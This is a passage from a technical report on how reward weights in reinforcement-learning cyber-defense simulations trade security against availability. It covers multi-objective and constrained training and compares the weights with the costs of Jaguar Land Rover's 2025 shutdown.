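The penalty that version 2 restored is smaller than it looks, because doing nothing loses more points. With 50 steps left, doing nothing subtracts 55 points, placing a decoy subtracts 30 and removing one subtracts 10. Whenever more than ten steps remain, removing a decoy loses the fewest points of the three, before counting the effects of the attacker's moves. This is an odd incentive for a defense built on decoys. Calculating the implied exchange rates would have revealed it before training.

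### One attacker under three names

The researchers also had the model rewrite the values of the attacker's moves to represent an aggressive attacker and a stealthy one. They trained a defender for each of the nine combinations and ran each for 50 episodes of 100 steps. The attacker's script never changed, and the attacker made each move about as often in one case as in another. The experiment therefore compares nine reward functions against a single attacker.

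The labels do not match the numbers well either. The stealthy attacker's moves have low immediate values but high recurring ones. A network scan at the first step of an episode subtracts about 300 points over the remaining steps, six times as much as an impact in the expert version. After eight steps, scanning, discovery and lateral movement all subtract more under the stealthy values than under the aggressive ones.

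This may explain a result that seems puzzling at first. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a defender may place fewer decoys against the stealthy attacker because its moves have low values. The version 1 defender did so. Before the first impact, decoys made up 35.1 percent of its actions against the stealthy attacker and 39.5 percent against the aggressive one. But the version 2 defender placed more decoys against the stealthy attacker, at 34.2 percent of its actions compared with 22.4 percent against the aggressive one. Version 1 agents also fell well short of placing a decoy at every step, so either training had not found the best policy or the simulator limited how many decoys they could place.

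The researchers compared the nine defenders by how long the attacker took to make its first impact, a measure that doesn't depend on the rewards. In 95 percent of episodes, the attacker needed more steps than the number shown in the table, so a higher number means a better defender.

| Defender's rewards | Expert attacker values | Stealthy values | Aggressive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 15 | 13 | 10 |
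| Proactive, version 1 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive, version 2 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The best result, 18 steps, came from a reward function written entirely by the language model. The one written entirely by the experts tied for second. Combining the model's values for either the attacker or the defender with the experts' values for the other gave worse results, between 10 and 13 steps. With 50 episodes, each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks, so a gap of a few steps is weak evidence that one reward function is better than another.

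Mukherjee and colleagues recommend switching between defenders according to the type of attacker. Their experiment doesn't support this, because a defender would see the same behavior from all three attackers. Their table supports the simpler approach of using the version 2 policy trained on the stealthy values and testing it again.

Time to first impact also leaves out the effort of running the defense. The experts valued a decoy at 20 points, presumably to represent the work of setting it up, which the measure doesn't count. The defender could not restore or isolate a machine, so the experiment did not test whether a language model would set sensible penalties for interrupting users. People chose an adjective, the model turned it into numbers, and people rejected the first set of numbers and accepted the second.

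Martinez and colleagues did not let their language model set the main weights. Its advice affects only a bonus, which is too small to outweigh a single restore penalty. Even so, their design contains a preference about disruption. When an intruder spreads to a machine that the model's latest advice doesn't mention, the software gives the full bonus for restoring it. The researchers call this fallback conservative. It is cautious about security, but it encourages an action that disrupts the person using the machine.

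### Paying for the mission

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence program has tried to avoid scoring the defender's actions. One of its projects, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, protects a convoy of self-driving trucks and scores only the outcome of the trip. A truck earns 5 points if it arrives on time with its cargo, 4 if it arrives late with its cargo, 2 if it arrives without cargo, whether on time or late, and 0 if it never arrives.

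According to the paper, mission-level rewards avoid human bias in deciding what the agents do. They do free the designer from guessing what a firewall change is worth. But this scheme treats two empty trucks as equal to one full truck that arrives late, and a commander who needs ammunition might weigh them differently. The paper describes the rewards as fairly abstract and says the project will develop them with stakeholders, who are probably the right people to make that judgment.

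### Keeping the scores apart

A second project from the same program postpones the choice of weights by replacing the single reward with a vector, a list with one number for each objective (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*). Invented returns for four policies illustrate how this changes the comparison between them.

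| Policy | Network defense | User access |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −10 | 40 |
| Middle | −30 | 55 |
| Open | −50 | 80 |
| Clumsy | −40 | 50 |

The middle policy beats the clumsy one on both objectives, so nobody should choose the clumsy one. Among the other three, a gain on one objective always means a loss on the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The best of the three depends on what the organization values, but nobody has to decide that to compute the front.

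O'Driscoll and colleagues built three games on CAGE Challenge 2, using its usual penalties and its Meander attacker.

| Game | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | All the CAGE penalties, added together | None |
| B | Attacker's access: the penalties for compromised machines | Disruption: the penalties for restores and for attacks that disrupt the operational server |
| C | All the CAGE penalties, added together | User access: +1 for each port a simulated user can reach on a randomly chosen machine |

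In preliminary runs of game B on the original network, the agent maximized the disruption objective every time, so there was no trade-off to study. To reach the maximum, which is zero, the agent must restore nothing and still keep the attacker from disrupting the operational server. This is further evidence that the near-constant restoring Bates and colleagues observed is not the best policy under the CAGE penalties.

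To make the problem harder, the researchers increased the workstations from five to nine and the enterprise servers from three to six, so that two servers led to the operational server instead of one. They also lengthened the episodes to 512 steps.

O'Driscoll and colleagues' main algorithm, a multi-objective form of PPO, estimates separately how much each action helps each objective. It applies the weights only when it combines those estimates to update the policy. With equal weights, game B ranks policies exactly as game A does, yet the multi-objective agents learned about 30 percent faster and finished with returns about 17 percent higher, averaged over ten training runs. Since the trade-off was the same, the gain must come from easier learning. They suggest that one objective may have been much easier to learn than the other.

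### Eleven settings of one weight

For game C, the researchers trained 11 policies, shifting weight from network defense to user access in steps of 0.1, and ran each for 1,000 episodes. The paper's appendix lists the returns below without their weights, but their order fits the paper's description of the results.

| Weight on user access | Network defense | User access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
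| 0.1 | −733 | 2,488 |
| 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 |
| 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 |
| 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Little changes up to a weight of 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, user access rises by nearly 80 percent while the defense score falls by 443 points, less than one point a step. Above 0.6, access gains its last 681 points while the defense score loses 3,417. At a weight of 1.0, the attacker reaches and disrupts the operational server.

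A designer who picked a weight of 0.1 or 0.9 in advance would have missed the good trade-off in the middle. An operator who sees the whole table can find it without having to interpret the weights, which is hard to do. At a weight of 0.6, for example, one reachable port for one step counts as much as one and a half restores, and few managers could say whether that is right.

The table also shows that training did not always find the best policy for a given weight. The policy trained at 0.3 beats the one trained at 0.4 on both objectives, so they cannot both be the best for their weights. The policy trained with equal weights has a combined return of 2,789 (3,662 minus 873), while the one trained at 0.6 reaches 3,658 by the same measure. Training used discounted rewards, which may account for part of the difference. An operator who wants equal weights would still do better with the policy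 trained at 0.6, so it is worth comparing the returns of the finished policies rather than choosing one by its training weight.

User access is a rough measure here. O'Driscoll and colleagues explain that the defender can open ports by starting extra services during an episode, and that restoring the machine closes them. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender starts services by setting decoys, so some of the gain in access may consist of fake services that no employee would use.

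Training 11 policies at four hours each took about 44 hours, and a third objective would multiply the number of combinations. So the researchers also tried a Pareto-conditioned network, a single neural network that learns the whole front. The operator gives it a target return for each objective and a number of steps, and it picks actions to match. After 48 hours of training, it did not work as intended, as different targets typically led to the same returns, with large variation between episodes. User access was mostly higher than with the separate policies, but defense was generally worse. The method learns from its most successful episodes, and when users and attackers behave randomly, it cannot distinguish episodes that succeeded through good policy from those that succeeded through luck.

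### What a weighted sum cannot find

Even with perfect training, a sweep like this one would miss some policies on the Pareto front, because a weighted sum finds only those on the front's outer edge and skips any where the front curves inward. In the invented example, the middle policy is on the front, but no choice of weights selects it. With equal weights, the strict and open policies both score 15 (half of 40 − 10, and half of 80 − 50), and the middle one scores 12.5. Shifting weight toward defense makes the strict policy win, and shifting it toward access makes the open one win.

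Chebyshev weighting, a nonlinear alternative, can find them. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best value achieved on each objective, here −10 for defense and 80 for access. With equal weights, it picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here it picks the middle policy, whose largest shortfall is 25, because the strict policy falls 40 short on access and the open one falls 40 short on defense.

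In game C, Chebyshev weighting made little difference. Some policies earned slightly higher returns, but more policies clustered at the extremes. The front in this game may have few dents, or training noise may hide them.

### Ranked objectives

An organization might prefer to rank its goals without setting an exchange rate between them. Ranked, or lexicographic, training optimizes the most important objective and uses the next one only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. If defense comes first in the invented example, the strict policy wins, and it would still win if the open policy offered 8,000 points of access instead of 80. Strict ranking is therefore an extreme exchange rate. Practical versions soften it by accepting policies that come close enough to the best on the first objective. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried a lexicographic algorithm on game C, but it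 ran slowly and had not matched the returns of multi-objective PPO when they submitted the paper.

A 2025 successor builds a ranking into an ordinary reward. Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, pair a goal that the defender either meets or misses with a metric x that measures what the defense cost. In one pair, the goal during an attack is to fool the attacker into claiming victory over a decoy without compromising a real machine. The metric combines the share of steps in which the defender intervened and the share of users' service events that went badly. The reward at the end of the episode is

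r = 0.5 × e^(−x²), plus 0.5 if the defender met the goal

A defender earns more than 0.5 if and only if it meets the goal, so within a single episode security takes priority over disruption, however large x becomes.

The ranking does not hold over many episodes, because the agent maximizes its average reward. Suppose one policy always meets the goal at x = 1, and another causes no disruption (x = 0) but meets the goal only some of the time. The first earns 0.68 per episode. The second earns more if it succeeds in at least 37 percent of episodes, so the agent would accept losing almost two attacks in three to avoid the disruption, which a true ranking would never allow.

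Molina-Markham and colleagues wrote 43 such pairs and trained a single agent on tasks of growing difficulty. On the hardest tasks, in a network of 200 machines, it stopped attacks better than an agent trained on one fixed task. The fixed-task agent gave users better service when there was no attack. In some of these tasks, the defender could not win just by isolating the infected machines, which rules out one easy degenerate policy.

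### Limits instead of weights

Constrained training, introduced earlier as a way to set an availability floor, enforces a limit through a penalty of adjustable size. In the version that *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the agent has to

maximize J − λ × (C − d)

where J is the return, C is the total cost and d is the limit on that cost. During training, the multiplier λ (lambda) tends to rise when the cost exceeds the limit and to fall when it doesn't. A fixed penalty has no such correction, a weakness that *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) gives as a reason for using the adaptive version in vehicle networks.

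At any given λ, the agent still maximizes a weighted sum, so the method has the same blind spot. Suppose the limit in the invented example is an average loss of 35 defense points. The middle policy satisfies it, but no value of λ makes that policy the best. Training would swing between the strict and the open policy. Using the open policy in five episodes out of eight gives an average loss of exactly 35 points and 65 points of user access, compared with 55 for the middle policy. This meets the limit, but a security manager might still object because the loss would be 50 points in most incidents.

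An average limit also permits individual violations. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared an adaptive multiplier with a rule that overrides unsafe actions, on standard control problems rather than networks. The best policies trained with the multiplier violated the hard limit at rates of 8 percent on a simulated pendulum and 35 percent on a four-rotor drone. By the end of training, those rates had risen to 43 and 59 percent. The override rule allowed no violations because it was designed to prevent them.

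For industrial control systems, *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) also proposes using a strong safety penalty to guide learning and a separate shield to check each proposed action. The shield checks whether the action stays within the plant's physical limits, has the required approvals and could be reversed by operators. Plant operators can then set the hard limits in their own terms, without converting them into reward points.

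### Changing priorities during an attack

The 11 policies from game C also allow priorities to change during an incident. O'Driscoll and colleagues demonstrated this by switching from the defense-only policy to the access-only one at step 256, and vice versa. The trends in both scores changed after the switch. The researchers suggest that a higher-level controller could choose among the policies using intelligence about likely attacks and users' needs.

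Mujtaba and colleagues get a similar effect from one trained agent. They combine its policy with a second one that favors actions protecting three important servers:

combined policy = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × protective policy

Each policy here assigns probabilities to the possible actions, so at α = 0.5 the agent in effect has an equal chance of following either policy at each step. Changing α requires no retraining. An adaptive version uses the trained policy until it detects an attack on one of the important servers, then follows the protective policy until the danger has passed.

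The table shows results for 200-step episodes on a network of 16 machines. The CAGE reward leaves out the three servers. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on those servers, and lower is better.

| Defender | CAGE reward, confidentiality first | Damage | CAGE reward, availability first | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy (α = 0) | −588 | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 |
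| α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 | −1,947 | 0.15 |
| α = 1 | −3,648 | 0.27 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 | −1,842 | 0.08 |
| Retrained with a bonus | −723 | 0.27 | −1,146 | 0.01 |

As in game C, middle values of α give the best trade-off. When confidentiality comes first, α = 0.5 prevents nearly as much damage as α = 1 and loses about a quarter as many CAGE points. At α = 1, the agent protects the rest of the network so poorly that it scores worse than a defender that only monitors.

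Retraining did better than either run-time method on this small network, but its advantage disappeared on larger ones. With 46 machines and availability given priority, the run-time defender with α = 0.5 still chose the protective actions about half the time, as intended, but at a loss of 11,627 CAGE points, more than the 8,343 that passive monitoring lost.

Several judgments stay fixed however the operator sets α. The damage measure gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and integrity and availability 0.2 each. Mujtaba and colleagues took these weights from earlier work and did not try to tune them. Restoring a compromised server counts as protecting availability, even though the restore interrupts its service. The operator can shift weight between defense and access in game C, but the defense score keeps the original relative weights from CAGE. *CSLE* (2026), a platform for training security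 agents, also has a single adjustable weight, the η described earlier, and its intrusion cost already includes any penalty the designer sets for the defender's actions.

The right setting for α also depends on what the attacker is targeting. Mujtaba and colleagues found that protecting the three servers lowered the CAGE reward much more when the attacker was targeting them than when it had another target. An operator choosing α in the first minutes of an incident would often not know what the attacker was targeting. So far only researchers have set these weights, in simulations where they knew the attacker's script, so there is no evidence yet on how well an operator would choose them.

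## Security against business continuity: a real shutdown and the weights in the gyms

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest manufacturers, found an intruder in its network at the end of August 2025 and responded by shutting down its own systems. The shutdown stopped its factories for about five weeks. The case is useful to compare with the gyms because outsiders have estimated the cost of the outage, and because it shows how hard it is to separate the cost of a response from the cost of an attack.

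### Five weeks without production

The attack took place on a Sunday, according to BBC reporting cited in ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover “did the right thing” shutting down systems*, and JLR sent workers at its Halewood and Solihull plants home or told them not to come in the next day. On September 2, JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had proactively shut down its systems to limit the damage, and that the shutdown had severely disrupted retail and production.

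On September 23 JLR extended the production pause to October 1. Two days later, it announced that it could again process invoices in volume, which let it start paying suppliers. Its parts warehouse was also returning to full operation, so dealers could keep servicing cars. None of the reward functions described above counts unpaid suppliers, so none would lead a defender to restore invoicing early. On October 7 JLR (2025) announced that engine production in Wolverhampton would restart the next day, followed by the car plants in Nitra (Slovakia) and Solihull. JLR (2026) later reported that output was back to normal by mid-November.

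The most detailed estimate of the loss comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents and is funded by the insurance industry, according to DW. It estimated that the shutdown cost UK organizations £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 of them. Each week of halted production meant nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles and a loss of £108 million in fixed costs and profit at JLR's British factories. Other analysts estimated about £50 million a week, according to a Reuters report cited in National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*. Even for a known outage at a known company, then, estimates of the weekly cost differ by about a factor of two.

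The £1.9 billion estimate may also be too high. The centre made it in October, assuming that output would climb in a straight line from October 8 to full production in early January 2026. JLR would lose half its normal output on average over that period, or nearly £700 million at £108 million a week. With full production by mid-November, the same method gives about £300 million. Suppliers' losses would shrink too, because the centre modeled them on the same production schedule.

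JLR bore over half of the estimated loss, and suppliers, dealers and other firms bore the rest. The Cyber Monitoring Centre describes suppliers that cut pay and laid off staff, and one that took out a personally backed loan to keep going. JLR introduced early payments to help its suppliers. The British government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, according to teiss, so taxpayers would lose money only if JLR failed to repay it.

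The company's accounts give firmer figures but combine the effects of several causes. For the quarter to September, JLR (2025) reported a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. US tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models contributed to the decline. Exceptional items came to another £238 million, of which WardsAuto attributes £196 million to the cyber incident. For the full year, JLR (2026) still reported a profit of £14 million before tax and exceptional items.

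### Attack damage and response costs

The attack itself did some damage. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) says the attack used ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files, and that investigators now suspect Russian hackers. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that the ransomware was a new kind and that there was apparently no ransom demand, which led some specialists to suspect sabotage. Nobody has published how many machines the attackers encrypted before the shutdown, or which ones. The Cyber Monitoring Centre says fewer technical details have emerged than usual for such cases.

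In its accounts, JLR attributes part of its lost revenue to production stoppages that it "initiated". Those stoppages may not be purely a response cost, because the lines would have stopped anyway if the ransomware had already disabled the systems that schedule production. Five weeks of halted production at £108 million a week comes to £540 million, and WardsAuto reports £196 million of cyber-related costs, but neither figure separates the harm the attackers did from the cost of JLR's own precautions.

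The response itself clearly caused some of the disruption. Palmer (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Ashish Shrestha, then JLR's head of information security, ordered more than 30,000 people to come on site and reset their passwords. The company's identity systems had not been compromised, but Shrestha wanted staff to be able to trust each other's messages, and a remote reset might have let an intruder who held an account choose its new password. He also told Muncaster that his team took its time over the recovery to rule out a follow-on attack. Some of the five weeks was therefore due to deliberate caution, though no one has said how many days.

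The largest gap in the record is what would have happened without the shutdown. The Cyber Monitoring Centre infers from the decision to shut down that there was at least a significant risk of attackers reaching the operational technology, the computers that control machinery. It adds that the restart in early October suggests little damage there. But the attackers may never have come close to the machinery, or the shutdown may have stopped them in time, and the evidence fits both explanations equally well. ITPro's headline verdict that JLR "did the right thing" is plausible, but there isn't enough public evidence to confirm or reject it.

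A gym can settle such a question because a researcher can replay an episode with the same random seed, leave out the shutdown, and measure the difference. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, argues that JLR had integrated its systems so tightly that it could only trust all of them or shut all of them down. (ISACA also blames social engineering for the break-in, which Shrestha denies, but the point about integration doesn't depend on that.) In most gyms, by contrast, a defender can isolate or restore one machine at a time, with a separate penalty for each.

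### Who decides on containment

NIST's 2025 guidance, the third revision of its SP 800-61, allows security software to contain an incident automatically and responders to choose the measures by hand. It says an organization's leadership may hold the authority to decide on the most disruptive measures, such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service. It also treats the owners of systems and business processes as a source of advice on priorities. Gyms don't divide authority this way, so the agent that may scan a machine may also wipe the server a factory depends on.

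The second revision, from 2012, gave more specific criteria for the choice: the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of services, the time and resources a measure takes, how completely it works, and how long it will stay in place. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US federal agencies, has a similar list that begins with the effects on an agency's mission and services.

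The gyms' reward functions cover damage and, in some cases, availability, but none includes lost evidence. Neither NIST nor CISA assigns weights to these considerations. In 2012, NIST advised each organization to define in advance what risks it will accept, because responders decide more easily when they already have a strategy.

### Damage, response and operational cost

The idea of comparing these costs in a single calculation predates the gyms by almost two decades. Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, objected that researchers judged detection systems by accuracy alone, as if every missed attack and every false alarm mattered equally. They separated three costs:

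- damage cost, the harm an attack does if nothing stops it
- response cost, the cost of acting against it
- operational cost, the computing resources needed to monitor and analyze events

Their operational cost excludes lost business, so it is narrower than the term suggests. They applied an additional penalty when a false alarm disrupted legitimate users.

From these costs they derived a simple rule: respond only if the damage cost is at least as large as the response cost, and otherwise just record the event. If the system responds to a real attack, the total is

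response cost + ε × damage cost

where ε (epsilon) is the share of the damage that happens before the response takes effect. A probe that merely scans the network may not deserve a response at all. Most gym rewards contain versions of the first two costs. The third usually appears only as the step that an analysis uses up.

To apply the rule to a shutdown like JLR's, suppose that an attack left to run would have stopped production for 15 weeks, an invented figure, while shutting down stops it for five. At £108 million a week, the company compares a certain loss of £540 million with a possible loss of £1,620 million, so shutting down is worthwhile if the attack has more than a one in three chance of succeeding. At £50 million a week the threshold is still one in three, because both losses are lost production. The exchange rate starts to matter when the harms differ in kind. If the attacker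 had wanted only customer records, JLR would have had to decide how much lost production it would accept to protect them.

Lee and colleagues made the values depend on each site's security policies and priorities. The gyms use the same calculation, but with one set of values for every site.

### Exchange rates in the gyms

The table converts the published weights into comparisons that a manager could accept or reject. The baseline for Yawning Titan is doing nothing, which earns half a point. The objections illustrate what each kind of organization could reasonably say.

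| Gym or study | Losses that count as equal | A hospital | A factory | A bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Restoring any machine, and 10 steps of a compromised workstation or 1 of a compromised server | Too cheap for a workstation where nurses check drug doses | Too cheap for the server that runs the line | Too expensive for a teller's computer, since the teller can use another |
| Tholl and colleagues | One isolation charge for an operational machine, and half a step of a compromised server | Too cheap for the patient records server | Acceptable if the line can run without the machine for a shift | Too expensive for a machine that can send payments, which the bank would cut off on suspicion |
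| Yawning Titan | Isolating a node, and 10.5 steps of one compromised node once more than 30 percent are compromised | Too cheap for a scanner in use, too expensive for a lobby display | Too expensive if the intruder could damage machinery | No compromise should be free, because one payment system is enough for a large theft |
| Eghtesad and colleagues (w = 1) | Reimaging a clean server, and 7 steps of a compromised one | An outage should count for more, since staff can often still read records on a compromised server | Harmless during a planned stop, expensive during a shift | A compromise should count for more, since the intruder could move money |
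| Han and colleagues (α = β = 1) | Cutting off all 100 nodes for 2 steps, and the penalty in the step when the critical server falls | Too cheap if the wards depend on that server | Acceptable if the machines keep running without it | Acceptable overnight to protect the account ledger |
| CAGE Challenge 4 | The charge for a restore, and 1 failed user task in phase 1 or a tenth of one in the active operational zone | The task could be an urgent blood test or a newsletter | The line may need hours to restart after a short outage | Too cheap just before the daily payment deadline |
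| Kunz and colleagues | Taking a fifth machine of ten offline, and more than 15 unopposed attacks | Each department needs its own limit | One machine can stop the whole line, so the share offline means little | Better to close for a day than to let even one attack run |

Changing the size of a weight would resolve some of the disagreements. Others arise because the gym leaves out the time of day, what a machine is for, and whether a spare exists. For example, no single restore penalty would suit a hospital that has both drug-dispensing computers and lobby displays.

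Even researchers using the same gym set different rates. Under Yawning Titan's published values, restoring a node is equivalent to 1.5 steps of a compromised node once the 30 percent threshold has been passed. In the simplified version that Bates and colleagues used, it is equivalent to 0.4 steps. An operator checking any of these rates also needs to know how long a step lasts, because an intruder can do far more in a long step than in a short one. A restore in CAGE Challenge 2 is equivalent to ten steps of a compromised workstation, which could be ten minutes or ten hours depending on whether a step represents a minute or an hour.

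CAGE Challenge 2 is the closest match to JLR because its network supports a factory. One disruption of the operational server by the attacker carries the same penalty as ten restores by the defender, so restoring all 13 machines one after another would be penalized little more than a single disruption. A shutdown by the defender arguably deserves a somewhat smaller penalty, since a controlled stop is less likely to damage equipment than an uncontrolled one and may be shorter. But a car that JLR didn't build in September 2025 was lost whether an attacker or the security team had stopped the line. CAGE Challenge 4's penalties for failed work follow that logic.

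### Convention or policy

Researchers who compare algorithms have good reasons to leave the weights alone. A benchmark needs fixed scoring, as the maintainers of CAGE Challenge 4 argued when users questioned its restore penalty. Nobody is running a car plant with these agents, and a company that wanted to could retrain one on its own weights. Retraining took O'Driscoll and colleagues about four hours per policy. On this view, equating a restore with ten steps of a compromised workstation is a convention of the benchmark and doesn't have to match real costs.

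That defense works when the ranking of the algorithms doesn't depend on the weights, which readers can check if action counts are published. In the November 2026 audit of CAGE Challenge 4, H-MARL lost fewer points than KEEP even without the restore penalty, and it restored fewer machines. It would stay ahead at any restore penalty of zero or more, so disagreement about the size of the penalty doesn't affect the comparison between the two finished policies.

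The MiniCAGE results are more fragile. Agents trained on the standard reward lost about 99 points per episode and made 85.6 restores, while those trained on the sparse positive-negative reward lost about 101 and made 75.2. If the scores and the counts describe the same runs, raising the penalty for a restore from 1 point to about 1.2 would reverse the ranking, and no security reason clearly favors 1 over 1.2. A researcher who reported only the score would therefore present an effect of the designer's choice of penalty as a difference between training methods.

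The case for treating the reward weights as policy is even stronger when someone proposes to use a trained agent. With ten steps left in CAGE Challenge 2, the threshold for restoring a server is a 10 percent chance of infection, and an agent acting at that threshold would wipe nine clean servers for every infected one. A manager who approved the agent because of its high score would also have approved that threshold, probably without knowing about it. Many organizations leave the decision to take down a critical server to senior people who are accountable for the consequences, which a gym's designer is not.

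However, an organization would find it hard to set the weights itself. JLR's managers could not have known in the first hours what a week without production would cost, since two sets of analysts later gave estimates that differed by a factor of two. Managers would probably find it easier to set a minimum level of availability or to choose among trained policies.

A shutdown also harms other companies. Less than half of the estimated loss from JLR's shutdown fell on them, but their share still came to hundreds of millions of pounds, and the suppliers had no say in how long the factories stayed closed. A carmaker that set its weights from its own accounts would leave out those losses, so it would underestimate both the cost of a long shutdown and the value of a fast, well-aimed response that kept the suppliers working.
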